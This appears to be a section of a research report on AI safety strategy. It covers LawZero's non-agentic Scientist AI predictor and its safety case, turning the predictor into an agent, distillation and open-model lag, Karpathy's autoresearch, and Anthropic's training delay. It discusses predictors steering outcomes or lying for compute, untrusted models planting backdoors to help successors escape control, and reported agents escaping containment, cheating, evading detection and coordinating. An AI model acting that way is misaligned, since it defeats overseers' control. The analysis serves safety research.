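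The design limits affordances by requiring final approval from an estimator that can only return probabilities. A second component, the generator, writes hypotheses and arguments, which have no effect until the estimator approves them. The design can therefore tolerate a misleading or even self-serving generator, provided that the estimator judges its output neutrally. Members of the public could ask only factual questions, not what an expert chemist would do in their position, because anyone who can repeatedly ask for an agent's next move has something close to an agent.

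The main difficulty in limiting goal-directedness is keeping the network from acquiring goals during training. A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and the intended result, an idealised scientist who only wants to understand, has no preferences about what happens in the world.

### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

Human writing is one source of unwanted goals, because people write to persuade, flatter and protect themselves, and a model that learns to continue their text learns to imitate this. LawZero's remedy, which it calls contextualization, is to rewrite the training data so that every record is a true statement. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain group made the claim on a certain date. Only measurements, program outputs and proved theorems are recorded as plain facts. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that engineers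 could decide whether to record data as fact or as a claim for a whole database at a time, and that a small percentage of errors would do little harm. The plain facts mainly serve to teach the network a form of words for stating what is true, which people can later use in their questions.

The network then has to explain the records. Whenever it meets "A wrote X", its possible explanations must include "X is true", and it has to give that explanation a probability. Suppose a manufacturer says that its new drug works. Before reading this, the system thinks the chance is 30%. The manufacturer would make the claim 95% of the time if the drug worked and 80% of the time if it didn't, so the claim raises the probability only to

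0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

Then an independent team reports a successful trial. Such a report is 80% likely if the drug works and 5% likely if it doesn't, so the probability that the drug works rises to about 0.89. A thousand copies of the manufacturer's claim would raise it almost no further, because a single press release would account for all of them.

The ideal version of this calculation starts from a prior, *P*₀, which favours simple theories, and updates it on the whole dataset *D*. The result is the Bayesian posterior:

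*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*)

The posterior is the probability that statement *y* is true given *x* and all the data. No computer can calculate it exactly for questions about the whole world, so LawZero would train a network, the predictor *Q*, to approximate it. The training penalty is zero only when *Q* matches the posterior on every question.

It is uncertain how well this would work for psychology or politics, where nearly all the records are claims. The network would have learned the "X is true" form mostly from mathematics, code and measurements. If the method fails in such fields, Bengio expects the predictor to give cautious probabilities, far from 0 and 1. That failure would be safe, but the predictor would be much less useful for judging how people will respond to an action, which it has to do to predict many kinds of harm.

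### Training that ignores consequences

The other source of goals is reward. Bengio objects to training an oracle by rewarding it for accurate forecasts, which earlier researchers had considered. He argues that such a system might gain by lying now to get more computing power later, or by making the world simpler and so easier to predict. LawZero would instead train the predictor only on a fixed set of past data. Training must not reward it for what happens after someone reads its answers, a condition LawZero calls consequence invariance.

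The condition also covers choosing between versions of a network. Developers may not keep the version whose answers had the best effects. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked most would violate the condition, even if it never used reinforcement learning.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. During training, people ask it what would happen if it gave a certain answer, without rewarding it for any of the possible results. This matters most for predictions that make themselves true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The system announces the chance of a move to the right, and any figure it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. A predictor could announce 75% whenever the marker is to the left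 of position 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, but together they would drive the marker to position 5 and keep it near there.

Accuracy alone cannot rule this out, so Bengio and colleagues add a symmetry condition. If two futures are equally likely in the prior and differ only by a relabelling, the predictor has to treat them alike. In the example, left and right are mirror images. If *b*(*z*) is the amount by which the forecast at position *z* exceeds 50%, the condition is

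*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

The predictor that steers towards 5 outputs 75% at both −3 and 3, so *b* is +0.25 at both and the condition fails. But a predictor that steers towards 0 outputs 75% at −3 and 25% at 3, which satisfies the condition. The condition therefore blocks steering only where the target has a mirror image elsewhere, and the real world may have few such neat symmetries.

### The July 2026 safety case

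LawZero published the paper in July 2026 as a formal safety case for the predictor. The safety case assumes designers have named a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, ordinary software uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of that event compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its released answers, taken together, would still raise the odds by more than a set amount.

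To get past the check, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm again and again, in ways that fit together. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into groups with about the same training penalty, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is 10⁻¹² and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a billion. If *C* is 10¹¹ instead, the upper limit rises to 10%. The proof takes only a few lines, so the case depends almost entirely on the reasons for thinking that *R* is tiny and *C* is modest.

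The reason for a tiny *R* is that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 people, with the predictor wrongly approving 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But if one misunderstanding about mental health caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of predictors had it, the share would be 1%. Neural networks often make this kind of systematic mistake. For example, models trained by weak graders sometimes find one trick that fools the grader on almost every prompt.

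Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a modest *C*. Training pushes towards accuracy, and nothing in it directly favours dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones. This is a better argument than rarity alone, since networks that produce fluent English are also vanishingly rare among random ones. Training reliably finds those networks because fluency lowers the penalty. Danger does not lower it, so training would concentrate on dangerous predictors only if some feature that improves accuracy happened to go with danger. Whether any feature does is an empirical question. For example, a network that has to predict strategic people may develop machinery for strategic planning, and nobody knows how often that machinery would influence the network's own answers.

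Neither number can be calculated directly. Random networks almost never have a penalty as low as a well-trained network's, so researchers cannot estimate *R* for the networks that matter by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar penalties. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. No measurement of either number appears to have followed since July.

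The paper also gives a weaker result for readers who doubt the argument about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the check, the predictor eventually will be too. The theorem adds protection against dangerous versions of the predictor that might appear earlier in training.

### What the case leaves out

Both results separately assume that the honest posterior is safe with the check in place. Small risks can also add up over many answers. Suppose the harmful event starts with odds of one in a million, and each answer adds 0.01 to the logarithm of the odds, which is too little to trigger the check. If these effects add, 1,000 answers multiply the odds by about 22,000, raising the chance of the event to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system would need to set a limit for the whole series of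 answers as well as for each one.

The posterior can also be wrong without any deception, because it is based only on the available data, which may contain little about a new hazard. The theory assumes that at least one of the candidate causal models is correct, that the data are informative and that nobody has selected them to produce a harmful result. It also assumes that giving no output is safe, which would not hold for a system that runs a power station.

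The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through cleverly written questions, or groups of predictors that influence one another. The network might also hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations, a problem the authors say they only partly solve. Most importantly for successors, they leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

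### Making an agent from the predictor

The 2025 proposal treated general agents mainly as something other people might build despite the risks. In the May 2026 interview, Bengio said he was working on one. He thought he had overemphasized the non-agentic predictor in his presentations, because the world was demanding and building agents. LawZero would first offer the predictor as a check on other companies' systems, and then use it to make an agentic Scientist AI.

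The construction begins with a question that the predictor can already answer: how likely is a given action, in this context, to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal? If *G* is the user's goal, *S* is the safety goal and *c* is the context, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

*Q*(*G* and *S* | *c*, do(*a*))

where "do" means that the agent actually takes the action. Bengio would add the same check on harm as before, and would have the system reject actions whose risk it cannot estimate reliably. As a program, this might be:

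```
best_value = 0
best_action = do_nothing
for action in possible_actions:
    if highest_plausible_harm(action, context) >= limit:
        continue
    value = predict(goal_and_safety, action, context)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
carry_out(best_action)
```

This is nearly the program that Karnofsky wrote out in 2011, except that it adds a check for harm and its last line carries out an action instead of reporting it. Running the new version repeatedly gives Tallinn's master program.

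Suppose a company asks the agent to free up space on a shared computer by the evening, and sets the limit on harm at 1%:

| Action | Goal met safely | Best estimate of harm | Highest plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the storage software | 93% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Delete all old files | 90% | 4% | 9% |
| Move old files to cheaper storage | 85% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Ask the owners and wait | 55% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

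Without the check, the agent would rewrite the software, and a check that used only the best estimate of harm would allow it. When the check uses the highest plausible harm, the agent rejects the first two actions and moves the files, which is eight percentage points less likely to succeed than rewriting the software.

### Why Bengio wants to train both parts together

An agent cannot try every possible action, so it needs a policy, a trained component that proposes promising ones. Bengio worries that if developers train the policy separately, by reinforcement learning against a fixed safety check, it could learn to exploit the check's mistakes, as models do with a flawed grader.

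Bengio proposes training a single network both to choose actions and to estimate how likely each action is to cause harm. Because the developers control the training of both, they can avoid optimising the policy in areas where the harm estimates are unreliable. Training would then put no pressure on the policy to find and exploit errors in those estimates.

That removes the opponent, but a network that misunderstands some kind of harm may still propose a harmful action and then approve it for the same reason. Choosing the highest-rated of many actions also favours overestimates, because an action can rank first by being good or by being overrated. Uncertainty estimates help only if they are high where the network is likely to be wrong. Bengio says the formal guarantee doesn't depend on those estimates. Like the predictor's guarantee, it would rest on training that always pushes away from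 the coordinated errors needed for a difficult and harmful goal. He told the podcast that the same kind of mathematics could be reused for the agent, but the July paper doesn't contain such a proof.

Unlike most current agents, which practise for rewards, this agent would study records of what other agents did and what happened next. Developers could add records of its own actions to the data for a later version, but Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor directly on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to remove. Learning from records gives up one advantage of reinforcement learning, which is practice in recovering from mistakes.

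The plan also changes what the system would do in science. In the March 2026 overview, a Scientist AI that found two theories equally consistent with past data would average them and would not seek an experiment to decide between them. In May, Bengio described an agent that picks the experiment likely to provide the most information, subject to a check that it won't harm anyone. The 2025 proposal had already pointed out that the predictor can calculate an experiment's value without having a goal of obtaining the result. The agent would also carry out the choice.

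### A confirmation of the argument, or a safer route?

Bengio's change of plan supports the deferral argument. He distrusts agents more than almost any other leading AI researcher, and has told specialists in reinforcement learning that their method is "evil". He set up an organisation to show that AI could be useful without agency. Within about a year he was planning to build an agent, citing demand. If someone with these views expects to build one, a rule that relies on everyone else declining to do so looks weak.

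The selection rule also shows how easily a predictor can be made into an agent. In the interview, the host recalled an earlier criticism that such a predictor would be too easy to convert, and Bengio agreed that he would do roughly what the critics described. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post written before the safety case appeared, criticizes the proposal for not addressing what would follow if it succeeded. One consequence is that other people could use the predictor without LawZero's precautions. Bengio accepts that someone could remove the check or tell the AI to "fend for yourself", and thinks preventing this will require international agreements.

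The other reading is that the case shows a better way to build the agent. Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning discover its goals afterwards, by testing it. Bengio's design puts the goal and the limit on harm in ordinary software that people can read, and uses a network with no goals of its own to make the predictions. If the design works, developers could build strongly agentic systems without the hidden goals that make the agency premise alarming.

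Both readings can be right because they are about different questions. The first is about whether people will turn tools into agents. Bengio's plan is good evidence on this, but only of an intention, since neither the predictor nor the agent exists yet at full scale. The second is about whether the result will be dangerous, and there is much less evidence on that. The only published guarantee covers the tool, and the most important numbers in that guarantee are unknown.

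### Cost and the missing demonstration

Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it could use the same kinds of network, the same raw data and most of the same software. Only the data processing and the training objective would change. Using it to check another company's equally capable model would roughly double the computing bill, though a network that specialises in predicting harm might be smaller. The agentic version would have to be as large as the best models, which would cost billions of dollars. According to Bengio, as of May LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for hundreds of millions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* gives the philanthropic total as $40 million.

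LawZero therefore plans smaller tests. In one, it would train a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In another, it would take an existing model and continue its training with the new objective. This would be much cheaper and produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch. Bengio hopes to see deception fall steadily as the extra training continues.

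Showing that the model has lost no ability may be harder. LawZero found that most of the open-weight models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores would then be weak evidence that the new objective had made the model less able.

Bengio also thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, because its explanations have to be consistent with one another. The host doubted this, since companies would presumably have invested in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies in a race have little attention to spare for a different method. The mathematics has been public since July. In November 2026, LawZero still described Scientist AI as something it was building and had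 not published a full-scale demonstration.

The plan may take too long even if the theory is right. Bengio said that the agentic version might take "more years than months", and other developers are already selling agents and using them in their own research. LawZero hopes that an early version of the predictor, used as a check on those agents, will reduce the risk enough to allow time for the rest of the plan.

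### Who should design the next AI

When the host asked what companies should stop doing, Bengio asked them not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation of AI. He called this the "most crazy, dangerous bet" and said companies were on course to make it. He worries because advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model that seems honest may only be behaving well for the test. If such a model writes code too long or complicated for people to check, it could hide a backdoor that helps a later and more powerful system escape control. One dishonest model could then corrupt its successors, even if people used it only for research.

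By September, Bengio had more reason for concern. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* refers to incidents over the previous few months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. These incidents are evidence that current agents can act against their developers' wishes, but not that any model has planted a backdoor in a successor.

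Bengio's request concerns trust, so it would still allow a trusted AI system to design another, which is the third use in the 2025 proposal. Researchers could ask the predictor how likely a new design is to escape control, or whether a piece of code has a hidden function. They would have less reason to suspect the predictor of protecting a future version of itself, because it would have no stake in the answer.

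But an honest predictor is especially likely to be uncertain or wrong about a more intelligent successor, since its data would contain no examples of such a system. If it is uncertain, it should advise against building the successor, and the laboratory then has to decide whether to wait. If it is confidently wrong, its honesty will not help, and the July safety case does not cover such mistakes.

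## Distillation, open weights and small-scale automated research

Bengio directed his request at the companies with the most capable models. One company's decision to agree, and also not to use its tools to build a strong agent, would matter much less if other developers soon had the same research help. They can train on the leading models' answers, download an open-weight model, or run automated research on a small budget.

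### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers send the teacher many prompts, discard the poor answers and train the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, as in pretraining. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to reason in similar steps without having to find them by trial and error.

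The best-known example dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a large model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used 800,000 examples, selected with R1's help, to train smaller models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), there were six, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, all based on Qwen and Llama models that other companies had released. DeepSeek trained each one on the full set of examples two or three times in batches of 64, or 25,000 to 37,500 weight updates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that, by DeepSeek's account, these models did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

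The same method works on records of agents doing tasks. In the SWE-smith experiment, training on about 5,000 of Claude's successful runs was enough to turn a weak programming model into a fairly good one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of agents writing code and using software. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Anthropic adds that distillers may also use a model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A rival can therefore use a leading model to grade answers and write tasks,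 as well as imitate its answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for what it called the largest known distillation campaign against it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times). Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper by publication. In September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies, and OpenAI accused Moonshot, of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

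China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic itself says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

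It is hard to say how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part", but this claim supports the export controls that Anthropic campaigns for. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

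ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Several of its competitors did distill rival models, if the accusations against them are true.

The first developer has some control over this route, because rivals can only copy outputs they can obtain. If it sold a model that answered questions but did not act, rivals could still use the model to grade answers and write tasks, but they would have to produce their own records of long agent runs to imitate. If it kept the model only for its own research, rivals would get no outputs, but the developer would give up the sales.

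### How far open models trail closed ones

Downloading an open-weight model is simpler, and the developer cannot later withdraw it or monitor how people use it. The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

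Epoch AI averages open models' lag behind closed models over every day in a period, so the average includes the time between releases. To account for uncertainty, it resamples the benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This rule gave an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. A stricter rule, which requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, gave six months.

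*How far behind are open models*, a forum post from May 2026, measures the lag on each benchmark as the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, such as 50%, and an open model passing it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons for its comparison.

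| Estimate | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | Public and private benchmarks | 8 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
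| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 |

Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more closely to public benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. However, private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. A laboratory's own researchers may have better, unreleased models, so the models available to outsiders are probably further behind those used for research inside Anthropic or OpenAI than the table suggests.

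### The lag on long tasks

Long tasks matter most for strong agency, and the evidence on them is mixed. AISI's main long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though on short tasks it was only four months behind. AISI treats the gap on long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. AISI also could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a plan.

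A month later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results for a stronger open model on the same network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven. An open model could therefore already carry out a 20-hour task by itself, but not reliably.

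Mozilla's figure looks better for open models. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can do tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, an open one should have about 7. But Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and METR has tested few open models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* pointed out that METR's most recent result for a Chinese model, from November 2025, was a horizon of 58 minutes.

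For the deferral argument, the lag matters less than whether open models are good enough to help with research. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By Raschka's measure, anyone can now download a model that scores higher than any model the public could use in May 2026. Anthropic's staff already relied on Claude for most of their code that month, though they also had models that the public did not.

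### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a small project in which a programming agent tries to improve the code that trains a language model. The loop is roughly this:

```
best_score = train_and_test(code, minutes=5)
while True:
    new_code = edit(code, history)
    score = train_and_test(new_code, minutes=5)
    history.append((new_code, score))
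    if score < best_score:
        code = new_code
        best_score = score
```

The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Measuring per byte keeps scores comparable if the agent changes how the model divides text into fragments. Every experiment trains for exactly five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, on a single graphics chip, according to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* from Garry's List.

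VibeCodeHQ gives the results of Karpathy's own runs. On one chip, the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. On eight Nvidia H100 chips, with Karpathy's larger training program nanochat, it tried 276 and kept 29. Most of the improvements were adjustments to settings, such as how many examples to process at once and how fast to change the learning rate. In another run, the agent worked for about two days on a 12-layer model and found about 20 useful changes.

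Karpathy then tested these changes in a full training run. adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that together they cut the time nanochat takes to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The gains therefore carried over from the small model to a larger one. But a GPT-2-level model is still tiny by current standards, and this is no evidence that the changes would help a model thousands of times larger.

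The agent cut training time by 11% in code that people had already optimised heavily. Training GPT-2 took 168 hours and cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat needed about two hours and $48 before the agent's changes. People and better hardware had made the job about 83 times faster, and the agent made it another 1.12 times faster.

Karpathy also found that some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and called such results "fragile". Running hundreds of experiments against the same test text makes lucky results likely. If a useless change had a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, and nearly all of the 276 changes were useless, about 14 would still have passed, almost half of the 29 that the agent kept. A researcher can remove most of these false improvements by testing the kept changes again on fresh text.

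This agent is weakly agentic because Karpathy chose the score and the agent worked on only one program. Its objective was better prediction, so the immediate product was a slightly better tool. As with AlphaEvolve, someone who wanted to build an agent could keep the loop and change the score to a measure of success on long tasks. Each experiment would then take much longer than five minutes, because a model has to attempt many long tasks before anyone can tell whether its training has improved.

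### What followers still lack

Computing power is the clearest limit on followers. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A training run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for one month would take about 14 months at Horinger.

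If the computing power needed for a fixed job falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power must wait almost two years to do what the leader can do today. The best Chinese open models are only months behind, so their developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways, perhaps through distillation and probably through efficient design. AISI estimated that a long test run cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which made less progress. The comparison of two sites also leaves out the other computing power that each country's developers can use.

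China's shortage of AI chips is likely to last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. AI chips need this memory in large quantities. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. American policy could change this quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

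Followers also lack private data. Large closed laboratories have more business customers, and they learn from those customers' work where their models fail. People who download a model's weights do not get this information, and they usually do not get the training data either. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

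Unpublished methods help the leaders too, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence behind METR's assessment. Companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek reduce this advantage by publishing a good deal about how they train agents, including how they generate tasks.

These limits affect some kinds of successor more than others. Almost anyone can put an open-weight model in a loop, and a small company can retrain one on a few thousand records of agents at work. Far fewer developers could pay for months of reinforcement learning on long tasks with a model as large as the best ones. If strong agency requires such training, the number of developers who could produce it will stay small for some time.

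### How spread weakens restraint

Suppose that *n* developers have tools good enough to help them build a strong agent, and that each independently declines to do so with probability *p*. The chance that all of them decline is *p*^*n*:

| Chance that each declines | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
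| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If three developers decide independently whether to build a strongly agentic successor, each has to be about 96.5% likely to decline for there to be a 90% chance that all of them do. With 30 developers, each has to be about 99.6% likely to decline. A level of caution that is enough for a few companies therefore quickly becomes too low as the tools spread.

The lag determines when this happens. Suppose three companies have such tools and each is 95% likely to hold back, so the chance that they all do is 86%. Four months later, an open model of the same quality comes out, and 27 more developers have enough computing power to use it. The chance that all 30 hold back falls to 21%. If the newcomers need another year to build an agent, restraint by the first three has delayed strong agency by up to 16 months. With the lag of eight to ten months found on private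 benchmarks, the maximum delay would be 20 to 22 months.

The first companies could use those months to prepare, since they would have better tools than anyone else. AISI makes this point about hacking, where the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a short time to fix vulnerabilities before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The formula also treats each developer's choice as final, but a company that declines this year can change its mind next year. If each developer has a 95% chance of declining in any one year, the chance that ten developers all decline three years in a row is only 21%, the same as for 30 developers in one year.

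Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the same events influence everyone. A serious accident or a new law could make all developers more cautious, while a breakthrough that made agents much more profitable could tempt them all. Suppose there is an 80% chance of conditions in which each of 30 developers is 99.5% likely to decline, and a 20% chance of conditions in which each is only 77% likely to. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all of them decline is now

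0.8 × 0.995³⁰ + 0.2 × 0.77³⁰ ≈ 0.69

This is more than three times the 21% calculated by assuming independence. If the average stays the same, shared influences of this kind always make unanimous restraint more likely than the simple formula gives.

But the average may change, because developers also react to one another. A company that would hold back if it had two competitors may see little point in doing so with 29, since it expects one of them to go ahead anyway. If *p* is 99% with three developers, the chance that everyone declines is 97%. With 30 developers, that chance is 74% if *p* stays at 99%, but 21% if *p* falls to 95%. One developer's decision to go ahead could also persuade others to follow, which might produce many strong agents rather than one.

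Followers also depend on the leaders, which strengthens the case for restraint. If the leading companies never build a strong agent, nobody can distil one, and followers will have to develop their own with much less computing power. The lag of months measured today is for followers pursuing a leader that keeps publishing, selling and demonstrating what works. If the leader stopped, followers would soon catch up with its last public model but might take much longer to go beyond it.

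## Anthropic's training delay and the value of extra time

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies should slow down enough to get through its most dangerous stretch safely.

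*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for its next models, so it moved pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

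The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a week would be a small part of the six-week delay.

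### Why six weeks became three days

The six-week delay postpones the start of one training run, and Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Staff can still run experiments, give existing models further training and have Claude write code. They lose only the extra help the next model would have given them if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

A simple calculation shows how small that loss can be. If the next model would make research *k* times as fast as it is with the current one, a delay of *T* days sets research back by

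*T* × (1 − 1/*k*)

With *T* at 42 days and *k* at 1.06, the setback is 2.4 days. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the setback is 14 days. Anthropic would lose the full 42 days only if all research stopped. The AI Futures Project uses a more complicated model but also assumes that research continues.

The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect, because it applies to every new model and directly limits how much new models help with research. The AI Futures Project's modelling implies these delays if the wait lasts throughout the period of rapid progress. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the group's latest model.

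| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

Amodei proposed the longer wait as a legal requirement. Lifland's estimate for that wait generously assumes that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

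The mathematician Olle Häggström found a 14-day delay absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, but research would continue with the previous model during each one. If every generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, each wait delays progress by 14 × (1 − 1/1.5), or 4.7 days, and all six delay it by 28 days, about the same as Lifland's four weeks.

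One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but someone replied that an insider would probably blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead. In a separate comment, someone pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice whatever the training schedule.

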